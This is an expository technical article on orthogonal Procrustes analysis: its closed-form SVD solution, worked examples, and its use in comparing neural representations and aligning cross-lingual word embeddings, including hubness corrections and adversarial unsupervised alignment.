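# Orthogonal Procrustes and Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment as Tools for Comparing Neural Representations

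## What it means to align two sets of vectors by a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis aligns two sets of vectors that describe the same items. It finds the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings the vectors of one set as close as possible to their counterparts in the other. The method comes from psychology, where several authors published solutions between 1952 and 1966, and has since spread to other fields, including market research and molecular biology. In the 2010s, language-processing researchers used it to translate words by training word vectors separately for two languages and then rotating one space onto the other. More recently, researchers have used it to compare what different neural networks have learned.

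A neural network turns each input into one or more vectors of numbers, called *representations* of the input. A model of words may assign each word a vector of 300 numbers, and a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) assigns each input the vector of its activations. A given coordinate, such as the 17th, usually bears no relation to the same coordinate in another model, even if the two models have the same design and learned from the same data. But the models may still arrange the items similarly, with similar distances and angles between them. Alignment removes the difference in coordinates so that one can see how closely the arrangements agree.

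### Why separately trained models end up in different coordinates

Much of the disagreement follows from the training objective. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* that the objectives of embedding models, which produce vectors for search or recommendation, usually depend only on distances or inner products between vectors. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

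A film recommender might predict how much a user will like a film from the inner product uvᵀ of a user vector u and a film vector v, both written as rows. Let Q be an orthogonal map, which is a square matrix with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and it leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. Replacing every u by uQ and every v by vQ gives the inner product uQQᵀvᵀ, which equals uvᵀ, so the predictions and the training loss stay the same. Any orthogonal map therefore turns a trained model into an equally good one. In 300 dimensions a rotation has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 independent angles, and the loss is the same for every setting of them. The setting that training reaches depends on chance factors such as the random starting values.

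Maystre and colleagues show the practical effect of alignment with MovieLens, a public collection of 25 million film ratings. They trained a recommender on six months of ratings, then retrained it as the six-month window moved forward. For the 5,000 most-rated films, they tried to recover each film's 100 nearest neighbours by comparing its vector from a later version with the other films' vectors from a reference version. This failed with the raw vectors but worked after they applied an orthogonal map from the later version to the reference version, which did better than any other alignment method they tried.

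The argument from inner products does not always apply, because some objectives allow more than a rotation and hidden layers often allow less. If the loss involves only inner products between users and films, multiplying the user vectors by any invertible matrix A and the film vectors by the inverse transpose of A changes no prediction. A penalty on the lengths of the vectors removes most of this extra freedom, because a general A changes lengths and a rotation does not. In hidden layers, many networks apply a function such as "replace negative numbers by zero" to each coordinate separately. A rotated copy of those activations would contain negative numbers that the layer could never produce, so the exact symmetry there is a relabelling of the units. Agreement between two hidden layers up to a rotation is therefore a hypothesis about trained networks that needs its own evidence.

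Psychologists had met the same freedom decades earlier in factor analysis, which explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. Rotating the loadings, the numbers that relate each test to each factor, does not worsen the fit, so two studies of the same tests could report quite different tables for the same structure. Bert Green published a method for rotating one table onto another in 1952. John Hurley and Raymond Cattell named the problem in 1962, according to the manual page for Stata's *procrustes* command, after the figure in Greek myth who stretched travellers or cut off their limbs to fit his bed. Peter Schönemann gave a general solution in his University of Illinois thesis, *A Solution of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*, which later accounts date to 1964. University Microfilms distributed the thesis in 1965, and *Psychometrika* published the article version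 in 1966. His solution improved on Green's by covering matrices of less than full column rank, those in which some columns are combinations of others. Schönemann usually gets the credit, but Ten Berge's *Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation for Two or More Matrices* (1977) lists five publications with a solution, by Green, Kristof, Fischer and Roppert, Cliff, and Schönemann.

### The problem and its solution

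Suppose two models each assign d numbers to the same n items. Write the first model's representations as the rows of a matrix X and the second model's as the rows of Y, so that both matrices have n rows and d columns. The pairing matters: row i of X and row i of Y must belong to the same item, or to items known to correspond, such as a word and its translation. These are the *paired items*, or anchors. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

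‖XQ − Y‖²

where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries of a matrix. In this case it equals the sum, over all items, of the squared distance between the rotated first vector and the second vector. The mismatch that remains under the best Q is the *residual*.

Expanding the square gives three terms:

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖XQ‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation preserves lengths, so ‖XQ‖² equals ‖X‖² for every Q. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to maximize tr(QᵀXᵀY).

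The tool for this is the singular value decomposition. Any square matrix, XᵀY included, factors as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values. Insert this into the trace. A trace stays the same when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so

tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀU S) = z₁₁s₁ + z₂₂s₂ + … + z_dd s_d

where Z = VᵀQᵀU. As a product of orthogonal matrices Z is itself orthogonal, its rows have length 1, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d. It attains that value when Z is the identity, which means

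Q = UVᵀ

and the smallest possible squared residual is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)

This is essentially Ten Berge's proof. It needs no calculus, and it also shows that a candidate Q is optimal exactly when QᵀXᵀY is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Schönemann's earlier derivation is longer and uses Lagrange multipliers to enforce the constraint, as Crosilla explains in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*. Matrix layouts differ between papers. Maystre and colleagues store items as columns, so they decompose YXᵀ and multiply by Q from the left.

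The decomposition takes little compute because the matrix is d × d however many items there are. The solution is unique if all the singular values are positive. With fewer items than dimensions, some singular values must be zero, and many different maps then fit the items equally well but differ on the rest of the space.

The closed-form solution depends on using the Frobenius norm. *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices* (Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025) compares this norm with two alternatives. The spectral norm measures only the largest singular value of the error matrix, and a "robust" norm adds up the distances without squaring them, so a few badly mismatched items have less influence. Neither alternative has a closed-form solution, so both need an iterative search. The Frobenius norm suits small errors spread over all entries, but it can have the same value for a fit that is perfect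 in most directions and poor in a few as for one that is mediocre throughout. In the paper's simulations and network tests, using the Frobenius solution for the other two problems often worked well enough and avoided the search.

### An example by hand

Let X have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let Y have the rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Then XᵀY has the rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0). Its singular values are 4 and 1, with U the identity and Vᵀ the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The solution Q = UVᵀ therefore equals Vᵀ, which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. It sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so the fit is exact. The formula for the squared error also gives zero, since ‖X‖² = ‖Y‖² = 5 and 5 + 5 − 2(4 + 1) = 0.

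If the second row of Y changes to (−1, 1), the first item still needs a 90-degree turn, but the second needs only 45 degrees. This is because (0, 1) points straight up and (−1, 1) points halfway between up and left. The matrix XᵀY now has the rows (0, 4) and (−1, 1). For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace is 5 sin θ + cos θ, which is largest when tan θ = 5, at 78.7 degrees. The maximum is √26 ≈ 5.10, the sum of the two singular values of XᵀY. With ‖Y‖² = 6, the squared residual is 5 + 6 − 2√26 ≈ 0.80.

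The compromise angle is much closer to 90 than to 45 because the fit weights each item by the product of its two lengths, which is 4 for the first item and about 1.4 for the second. The short vector contributes 0.65 of the 0.80 error. In real data, a few very long vectors can likewise determine the rotation for all the others. Rescaling every vector to length 1 beforehand makes the fit weight all items equally.

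### When an exact fit exists

An orthogonal map that carries X exactly onto Y exists if and only if XXᵀ = YYᵀ. Each of these n × n matrices contains the inner products between all pairs of items within one model, and no coordinates.

If Y = XQ for an orthogonal matrix Q, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, suppose XXᵀ = YYᵀ. The squared length of a weighted sum of vectors depends only on the weights and the inner products among the vectors, so any weighted sum of the rows of X has the same length as the same weighted sum of the rows of Y. In particular, if one of these sums is zero, so is the other. The map that sends each row of X to the corresponding row of Y therefore extends consistently to all weighted sums and preserves their lengths. The rows of X and the rows of Y span subspaces of the same dimension, so the orthogonal complements of these subspaces also have the same dimension,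 and any length-preserving linear map between the complements completes the orthogonal map.

In the example, XXᵀ has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). YYᵀ is the same for the first version of Y, but for the second it has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), and no rotation can remove that difference. Two spaces that differ only by an orthogonal map are *isometric*, meaning that distances between corresponding items are the same in both.

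Trained models never meet the condition exactly, so we need to know how much the fit worsens as the tables differ more. Maystre and colleagues prove that after the best orthogonal map, the average squared distance between paired vectors is at most √(2d) · δ, where δ² is the average squared difference between corresponding entries of the two tables. They also construct a case that attains the bound, so it cannot be improved in general. But the bound is loose for high-dimensional models. With d = 768, the factor √(2d) is about 39. Vectors of length 1 always have an average squared distance of at most 2 after the best alignment, so the bound is informative only when inner products typically differ by less than about 0.05. Across all 21 pairings of seven text-embedding models, Maystre and colleagues measured distances well below the bound.

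### Choices before the fit

Basic Procrustes rotates the vectors about the origin, so the result depends on where the origin lies. Centring removes differences in position by subtracting from each matrix the mean of its rows. Crosilla recommends it as the first step, because the best fit with a free translation is the same as the ordinary fit after centring both matrices. In the altered example, centring lowers the squared residual from 0.80 to 0.34. However, it can discard information if the model's training objective was built on inner products. Shifting the whole space changes inner products but not distances, so the position of the origin is part of what such a model learned. Centring can also help with systems that embed text and images in one space, which tend to keep the two kinds of vector in separate regions. Maystre and colleagues got their best results in mixed searches when they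 first rotated one kind onto the other and then centred both.

Gower (1975), in *Generalized Procrustes Analysis*, extended the name Procrustes to fits that also allow shifting and uniform stretching, and remarked that this was closer to the spirit of the story. Stretching does not affect the best Q, and the best factor for X is the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖². Depending on the data, stretching can greatly reduce the residual. An example in the Stata manual compares the positions of 20 towns and villages on John Speed's 1610 map of Worcestershire with their positions on a modern survey map. With translation, a rotation of 10.3 degrees and a scale factor of 2.36, the residual is 0.4% of the variation in the modern positions. With the scale factor fixed at 1, the rotation is the same but the residual is 33%.

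The scales fitted in the two directions are reciprocals only when the fit is perfect. Fitting Speed's map to the modern one gives a factor of 2.3556, and fitting the modern map to Speed's gives 0.4228. Their product is 0.996 instead of 1. The shortfall of 0.004 equals the residual as a share of the variation, so it grows as the fit worsens. Dividing each centred matrix by its own Frobenius norm before fitting avoids the problem, since X and Y then enter on equal terms. This normalization matters when the residual is used as a distance between models.

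Models also differ in width. If X has 768 columns and Y has 300, one can append 468 columns of zeros to Y, as Gower does, and as Maystre and colleagues do with text-embedding models of different sizes. The zeros change no length or angle, so the smaller space keeps its shape. But they set a minimum on the residual, because any part of X that the map rotates into the extra columns is compared only with zeros. The alternative is to reduce the wider matrix first, for example to its 300 directions of greatest variance. This removes that minimum but discards part of one model's representation before the comparison.

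Half of all orthogonal maps are rotations, with determinant 1, and half are reflections, with determinant −1. A rotation cannot be changed gradually into a reflection without passing through maps that are not orthogonal. The difference can matter in shape analysis. To exclude reflections, Gower changes the sign of the column of U or V that belongs to the smallest singular value whenever UVᵀ has determinant −1. There is usually no reason to exclude them when comparing neural representations, because reflections preserve inner products just as rotations do, and "rotation" in this literature normally includes both. In the altered example the best map is a true rotation, and the best reflection leaves a squared residual of 4.68.

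### From permutations to non-linear maps

Orthogonal maps belong to a sequence of classes, each containing the one before it. Permutations only reorder the coordinates. Orthogonal maps can also mix them, as long as they preserve lengths and angles. General linear maps can also stretch, shear or flatten the space, and non-linear maps can bend it. The table applies each class to the altered example, where X is unchanged and Y has rows (0, 2) and (−1, 1).

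| Class of map | Freedom in d dimensions | What it preserves | Smallest squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | d! orderings | individual coordinates, lengths, angles | 5 |
| Orthogonal | d(d − 1)/2 numbers | lengths, angles | 0.80 |
| General linear | d² numbers | straight lines, the origin | 0 |
| Non-linear | no fixed limit | nothing in general | 0 |

Enlarging the class of allowed maps can never worsen the best fit, so a smaller residual is not by itself evidence that the larger class is the right one. For example, a general linear map can send two independent vectors in two dimensions to any two target points, so its residual is zero whether or not the two sets are related. Orthogonal maps have a milder form of this weakness when there are few items and many dimensions.

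The classes also support different conclusions about two models. A good fit by a permutation means that the two have much the same units in a different order. A good fit by an orthogonal map means that the items form the same figure in both spaces. A good linear fit from X to Y shows only that Y's coordinates can be computed as weighted sums of X's. A linear map from Y to X may still fit poorly, because the first map may have flattened directions that exist in X but not in Y. Sufficiently flexible non-linear maps can fit any pairing in which different items have different vectors, so a good fit on the anchors means little unless the maps' complexity is limited.

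Fitting two less restricted kinds of transformation shows how much the orthogonality constraint worsens the fit. On the Worcestershire maps, the orthogonal fit leaves a residual sum of squares of 1,973. Stata's "oblique" fit, which does not require the axes to stay perpendicular, leaves 1,968, and an unrestricted linear map leaves 1,833. Each residual is about 0.4% of the variation, so rotation and scale account for nearly everything that any linear map could.

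With embedding models, the map with the smaller residual can be the worse one to use. Maystre and colleagues searched document collections embedded by one model using queries embedded by another. Without alignment, retrieval failed almost completely. They then fitted an orthogonal map and an unrestricted linear map on 10,000 randomly chosen documents, roughly the number beyond which more data stopped helping. The linear map had the smaller residual by construction, but the orthogonal map generally retrieved better, especially when the new query model was stronger than the old document model. They attribute this to useful information in the stronger model's geometry, which a rotation preserves but a least-squares linear map partly loses by fitting the weaker model's geometry. When the query model was the weaker of the two, the unrestricted map sometimes retrieved better.

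## Word translation moves from a linear map to a rotation, 2013–2017

Translation with word vectors began with an unrestricted linear map, which researchers narrowed to a rotation over the next four years. The vectors come from text in one language at a time. Skip-gram, a simple neural network that Tomas Mikolov and co-workers introduced in 2013, learns them by predicting which words appear near a given word. It gives each word w an input vector v_w and an output vector u_w, and it computes the probability that word c occurs near w as

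p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σₗ exp(u_l · v_w)

where the sum runs over all words l in the vocabulary. "School" and "university" occur in similar contexts, so training pushes their vectors together. A sister model, CBOW (continuous bag of words), predicts a word from its neighbours and tends to learn very similar vectors.

Skip-gram, like the film recommender without a penalty on length, determines its vectors only up to an invertible linear map. Its training objective therefore gives no reason to expect the vectors of two languages to match by a rotation rather than a more general linear map, and only experiments could show whether they do.

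In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) noticed that the vectors for the English numbers one to five formed nearly the same shape as the vectors for the Spanish *uno* to *cinco*, and that the vectors for some animal names were also arranged similarly in the two languages. They attributed this to languages describing the same world, in which, for example, a cat is smaller than a dog. The plots are weak evidence because they projected each set of vectors to two dimensions and then rotated it by hand to emphasize the similarity.

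Their translation test is stronger. They translated the 5,000 most frequent English words into Spanish with Google Translate, then looked for the unconstrained matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², where the rows of X are the English vectors and the rows of Y are the Spanish ones. To translate a new word with vector x, they computed xW and returned the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine with it (the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths). *Precision at 1*, or P@1, is the share of test words for which this nearest neighbour is a correct translation.

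On the next 1,000 most frequent words, the linear map's P@1 was 33%, compared with 13% for choosing the Spanish word with the most similar spelling and 19% for comparing raw counts of neighbouring words. With vectors from several billion words of news text, the linear map reached 53%. These figures are somewhat low because Mikolov and colleagues counted synonyms as errors. They suspected that the true relation was a rotation with some scaling, but they did not constrain W to that form, and their best English–Spanish result on the smaller corpus used 800 dimensions for English and 200 for Spanish.

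### One measure of closeness for every step

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015) objected in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation* that this procedure used three different measures of closeness. Skip-gram trains on inner products, least squares fits W by Euclidean distance, and the search for a translation ranks candidates by cosine. A mapped vector can be close to its target in Euclidean distance and still have a low cosine with it, especially if both are short.

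To fix this, they divided every word vector by its length during training, which makes the inner product and the cosine identical, and then fitted W by maximising the sum of cosines between mapped words and their translations. The inner product of a mapped word and its translation equals their cosine only if the mapped vector also has length 1. Only orthogonal square matrices keep every unit vector at length 1, so orthogonality entered the field as a way to keep mapped vectors normalised.

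For unit vectors and an orthogonal Q, ‖xQ − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(xQ, y). Maximising the cosines is therefore the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which psychologists had already solved in closed form. Xing and colleagues approximated this solution by alternating gradient steps with a step that reset all singular values of the map W to 1. In a cross-validated test on 6,000 English–Spanish pairs, their best P@1 was 41.0%, against a best of 35.4% for the unconstrained map. Because they had both normalised the vectors and constrained the map, the comparison does not show which change mattered.

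Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2016), in *Learning principled bilingual mappings of word embeddings while preserving monolingual invariance*, separated the two and used the exact solution. Their own argument for a rotation was that a map should not damage the relations among source-language words. They tested this with analogies, such as "what is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*?", which are answered by adding and subtracting word vectors. With the original English vectors, 76.7% of the answers were correct.

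The translation experiments used an English–Italian dataset from Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, which became the common benchmark. It has 300-dimensional vectors, 5,000 training pairs, and 1,500 test words spread evenly over five frequency bands. Each test word has 200,000 Italian candidates. The scores are percentages.

| Preparation of the vectors | Translation, free map | Translation, rotation | Analogies, free map | Analogies, rotation |
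|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| Unit length | 33.8 | 36.9 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| Unit length, then centring | 38.5 | 39.3 | 73.7 | 76.6 |

The rotation preserves the analogy score by construction, while the free map lowers it by about three points. The rotation also scores higher on translation in every row, but its lead in the last row is 0.8 points, or about a dozen test words. Centring improved the free map more than switching to a rotation did. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that the gain in the earlier English–Spanish work came solely from orthogonality, since unit length added almost nothing to the rotation. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their test, because they normalised finished vectors, whereas Xing and colleagues normalised throughout training.

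In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) independently reached the same closed form and gave another argument for it. The similarity between an English and an Italian word should not depend on the direction of translation, so if W takes English to Italian, Wᵀ must take Italian back to English. A round trip should return the original vector, so xWWᵀ should equal x for every x, which makes W orthogonal. They compare the two vector spaces to maps of England drawn by two cartographers without a compass, identical except for their angle. The argument shows what a consistent linear map would look like if the two spaces matched, but only translation scores can test whether they do.

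Smith and colleagues tested a very poor dictionary, made by pairing the 47,074 character strings that occur in both vocabularies, such as "London" and "DNA", without checking that the meanings agreed. The free map fitted to these pairs translated 1.0% of the test words correctly. The rotation, with the improvements to retrieval described below, translated 39.9% correctly, compared with 43.1% with the proper dictionary. Better retrieval alone cannot explain the gap between the two maps, because a free map with the corrected retrieval of Dinu and colleagues reached only 6.0%. Smith and colleagues also fitted a rotation to 500,000 pairs of translated sentences, representing each sentence by the normalised sum of its word vectors. This rotation translated single words with a P@1 of 42.8%.

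### Hubs, and two ways to discount them

Even with a good map, the final search for the nearest neighbour can fail. In high-dimensional spaces a few vectors, called *hubs*, are nearest neighbours of very many others, a tendency known as *hubness*. Dinu and colleagues measured it by counting how often each Italian word appeared among the 20 nearest neighbours of the 1,500 test items. When they searched with the true Italian vectors of the test words, no candidate appeared in more than 11 lists. When they searched with English vectors mapped into the Italian space by least squares, the maximum was 57 in one version of the fit and 40 in another. Many of the hubs were junk from the web. The nearest neighbour of "backwardness" was "11/09/2002", which was also among the 20 nearest neighbours of 109 other English words.

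Hubs tend to lie near the average of the query vectors, where they are moderately close to everything. Least squares makes hubness worse because its predictions vary less than the vectors they predict, so the mapped words crowd towards the middle of the space. In *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) proved under a simple model of the data that mapping the target words into the source space, rather than the reverse, produces fewer hubs, and they confirmed this on bilingual word lists. A rotation does not shrink the vectors, so it removes this cause of hubness, but hubs can still form because they also occur within a single space.

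A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose a rotation has carried three English words into the Italian space, with these cosines:

| | gatto | cane | cavallo | 11/09/2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| dog | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| horse | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The date has the highest cosine in every row, so P@1 is zero. The right answer can still be read from the columns, because *gatto* is much closer to "cat" than to the other English words, while the date is equally close to all three. Dinu and colleagues therefore ranked all the queries by their similarity to each candidate and chose the candidate for which the query ranked highest, using the cosine to break ties. On their benchmark, with 5,000 training pairs, this raised P@1 from 30.3% to 37.7%.

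The *inverted softmax* of Smith and colleagues turns the same idea into a probability. An ordinary softmax would divide exp(β cos) for each candidate by the sum over all Italian candidates, where β is a constant that sets how sharply the scores differ. The inverted version divides by the sum over English words:

P(x → y) = exp(β cos(xQ, y)) / (αₓ Σₓ′ exp(β cos(x′Q, y)))

Here αₓ only makes the probabilities for x add up to 1. With β = 10, the ordinary softmax gives "cat" a 56% chance of meaning the date and a 34% chance of meaning *gatto*. The inverted softmax gives 25% and 59%, because the sum in the date's denominator is large.

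*Cross-domain similarity local scaling*, or CSLS, comes from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, whose main subject was learning the map without any dictionary. It corrects the cosine for how crowded the neighbourhood of each vector is:

CSLS(xQ, y) = 2 cos(xQ, y) − r_T(xQ) − r_S(y)

The term r_T(xQ) is the average cosine between the mapped word and its K nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the target word and its K nearest mapped source words. In the example with K = 2, r_T is 0.625 for "cat", and r_S is 0.50 for *gatto* and 0.65 for the date. So *gatto* scores 1.20 − 0.625 − 0.50 = 0.075 and the date scores 1.30 − 0.625 − 0.65 = 0.025. For a single query, r_T is the same for every candidate and does not affect their ranking, but it matters when comparing the scores of different source words.

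CSLS is more practical than the inverted softmax, whose β must be tuned on known translations. Conneau and colleagues got essentially the same results with K at 5, 10 or 50, and used 10. The inverted softmax also seems more erratic. When Smith and colleagues used it to find English translations of Italian sentences, P@1 fell from 65.6% to 48.6%.

For supervised English–Spanish translation with 5,000 training words, a Procrustes rotation had a P@1 of 77.4% with plain nearest neighbours, 81.1% with the inverted softmax and 81.4% with CSLS. The gain from CSLS over nearest neighbours was 5.1 points for English–German and 7.2 for English–Esperanto, but only 2.1 for English–Chinese.

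The published scores on the English–Italian benchmark separate the contribution of the map from that of retrieval:

| Map | Retrieval | P@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, as in Mikolov and colleagues | Nearest neighbour | 33.8 |
| Least squares, as in Dinu and colleagues | Reversed ranking | 38.5 |
| Rotation, Smith and colleagues | Nearest neighbour | 36.9 |
| Same rotation | Inverted softmax | 41.7 |
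| Same rotation, weakest directions dropped | Inverted softmax | 43.1 |
| Rotation, Conneau and colleagues | CSLS | 44.9 |

The "weakest directions" are those with the smallest singular values in the Procrustes solution. Of the gain from 33.8% to 43.1%, the rotation accounts for 3.1 points, the inverted softmax for 4.8 and the dropped directions for 1.4. An unconstrained linear map with corrected retrieval beat a rotation without it. All of these gains together are smaller than the effect of the training text. When Conneau and colleagues replaced the benchmark's vectors with ones trained on the English and Italian Wikipedias, the score for the same Procrustes and CSLS method rose from 44.9% to 63.7%. They attributed only about two points of that rise to the newer word-vector model, and suspected that word co-occurrence patterns are more similar between the two Wikipedias than between the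 two earlier corpora.

### Why a narrower class of maps translated better

A free map always fits the training pairs at least as well as a rotation, so its disadvantage must appear on new words. Overfitting may explain this, because a free map has about twice as many adjustable numbers. The English–Spanish experiments of Xing and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. As they raised the dimension of both spaces from 300 to 500 to 700, the P@1 of the free map fell from 30.4% to 25.8% to 20.7%, while that of the orthogonal map rose from 39.0% to 39.9% to 41.0%. The collapse of the free map on the dictionary of identical strings is also consistent with overfitting, since a map with more freedom can fit wrong pairs more closely.

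Overfitting was probably a real problem for small dictionaries and high dimensions, but a minor one for the standard benchmark. Dinu and colleagues tried ordinary regularisation, which penalises large entries in W and should have fixed the free map if overfitting were its only problem. With plain nearest neighbours and 5,000 pairs, it lowered P@1 from 30.3% to 27.7%. With their corrected retrieval, it raised P@1 from 20.9% to 28.7% at 1,000 pairs and made no difference at 5,000.

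The other explanation is that a free map distorts the source language. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *Generalizing and Improving Bilingual Word Embedding Mappings with a Multi-Step Framework*, showed where the distortion comes from by splitting least squares into a chain of simpler operations. It is equivalent to the following steps, up to a final rotation that changes no similarity:

1. Rescale each language so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated.
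2. Rotate both languages into a shared space.
3. Multiply each shared direction of the source language by the correlation between the two languages in that direction.
4. Give both languages the variances of the target language.

The Procrustes method uses only step 2. With plain nearest neighbours it scored 39.3% on English–Italian. Adding steps 1 and 4 lowered this to 38.0%, but restoring each language's own variances gave 39.5%, so the loss came from imposing the target's variances on the source. Step 3 also lowered the score somewhat, so the rotation beat ordinary least squares. Applying step 3's weights to the target language instead gave a linear map that scored 43.8%, better than the rotation. This parallels the earlier finding that mapping from target to source reduces hubs.

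Joulin, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Loss in Translation*, attributed the problem to the squared error. They compared free and orthogonal maps across ten translation directions, always with CSLS retrieval. Under the squared error, the orthogonal map averaged 66.8% and the free one 61.5%. Much of that gap comes from Chinese–English, where the free map scored 4.0% and the orthogonal map 36.7%. Over the other nine directions, the orthogonal map led by about 2.3 points. They then trained the map on a loss built from CSLS, to match the retrieval criterion. Under this loss the free map averaged 71.0%, slightly better than the 70.2% of a map that could not stretch any direction. The free map also did not damage the source-language embeddings, whose average analogy accuracy over seven languages was 57.3% before the mapping and 58.5% after it.

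On this view, the rotation partly compensated for a mismatch between the loss and the task, a problem similar to the inconsistency that had led to the constraint in 2015. The constraint also does more harm when the two spaces have different shapes. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, estimated that the English and French spaces are close to isometric, while the English and Hindi spaces are much less so.

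## Alignment without a dictionary, 2016–2018

If two spaces are close to isometric, fitting the rotation may not require a dictionary, because the shapes of the two point clouds can be enough to match the words. Suppose three English words form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and their Italian translations form the same triangle. Only one pairing of the corners preserves all the lengths, so the lengths determine the translations. An equilateral triangle fits onto its copy in six ways, so its side lengths can't determine which pairing is correct. Matching without known pairs therefore requires clouds that resemble each other and are irregular enough to fit in only one way.

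The problem has two unknowns, a rotation Q and a permutation matrix P that reorders the Italian words so that each one stands in the row of its English translation:

minimise ‖XQ − PY‖² over Q and P

If the word matching P is known, finding the rotation Q is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If Q is known, finding P is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in time proportional to n³. If neither is known, one could guess Q, solve for P, refit Q and repeat. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) note in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* that this quickly converges to a bad solution even on small problems. Most of the methods from these years are ways to find a better first guess.

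### The first adversarial attempts

Miceli Barone (2016), in *Towards cross-lingual distributed representations without parallel text trained with adversarial autoencoders*, adapted a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator, which produces artificial samples, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the generator was a map applied to English word vectors, and the real samples were Italian word vectors. If the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two, the mapped English vectors have the same distribution as the Italian ones.

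This plain version failed because the generator soon mapped every English word to nearly the same point, which was enough to fool the discriminator. To prevent this, Miceli Barone added a decoder that had to recover the original English vector from the mapped one. The map was a matrix W and the decoder was its transpose, so perfect reconstruction requires WWᵀ to be a multiple of the identity, which pushed the map towards a rotation with uniform scaling.

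With 100-dimensional vectors trained on about 1.5 million Wikipedia sentences per language, some mapped words were near their translations or related words. The nearest Italian word to "rain" was *gelo* (frost). Most place names mapped poorly, and the nearest neighbour of "France" was *Radiomobile*. Miceli Barone judged the method not competitive with other approaches.

Meng Zhang and co-workers published a similar system in 2017 that added noise during training. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, reran it on the data Zhang's team had used, which had 50-dimensional vectors and small vocabularies. Its accuracy averaged 68.2% for Spanish–English, but the best value of one training constant differed between language pairs, and the wrong value gave 0% for Turkish–English. On the 300-dimensional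 English–Italian benchmark, it scored 0% with both values tested.

### Adversarial alignment step by step

Conneau and colleagues dropped the decoder and kept the map close to orthogonal instead. They used 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, a word-vector model, trained on each language's Wikipedia. Let p(z) be the probability that the discriminator gives to a vector z being a mapped source word rather than a true target word. With n source vectors xᵢ and m target vectors yⱼ, the discriminator minimises

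L_D = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢW) − (1/m) Σⱼ log(1 − p(yⱼ))

and the map W minimises the same loss with the labels exchanged:

L_W = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 − p(xᵢW)) − (1/m) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ)

The second sum in L_W does not contain W, so only the first affects the map. Training alternates between the two losses, taking one gradient step on each. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, p is 0.5 everywhere and both losses equal 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Neither loss uses word pairs, and the discriminator takes one vector at a time as input. It can therefore learn only where in the space mapped words are denser than target words.

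The discriminator is a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units. Conneau and colleagues randomly deleted a tenth of its input values and smoothed its predictions, both common ways to keep a discriminator from becoming too confident. They trained it on only the 50,000 most frequent words of each language. Rare words have less reliable vectors, and including them slightly worsened the results. Whether they sampled these words uniformly or by frequency made no noticeable difference.

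After each training step, a second update keeps the map close to orthogonal:

W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

The update turns each singular value s of W into s + βs(1 − s²), so 1 stays the same, 1.1 falls to about 1.098, and 0.9 rises to about 0.902. Each application closes roughly 2% of the gap to 1. The rule uses only matrix multiplication, whereas the full reset that Xing and colleagues used requires a singular value decomposition. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (Cole, 2019) explains the rule as a single gradient step on a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖². The constraint also rules out the collapse that Miceli Barone saw, since a nearly orthogonal map cannot send all words to one point.

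#### Procrustes refinement

The adversarial map is only a rough fit, partly because the discriminator gives rare words the same weight as common ones. Conneau and colleagues therefore used it to build a dictionary from the most frequent words, keeping only *mutual nearest neighbours*, pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour under CSLS, the cosine score corrected for crowding. They then fitted an ordinary Procrustes rotation to that dictionary.

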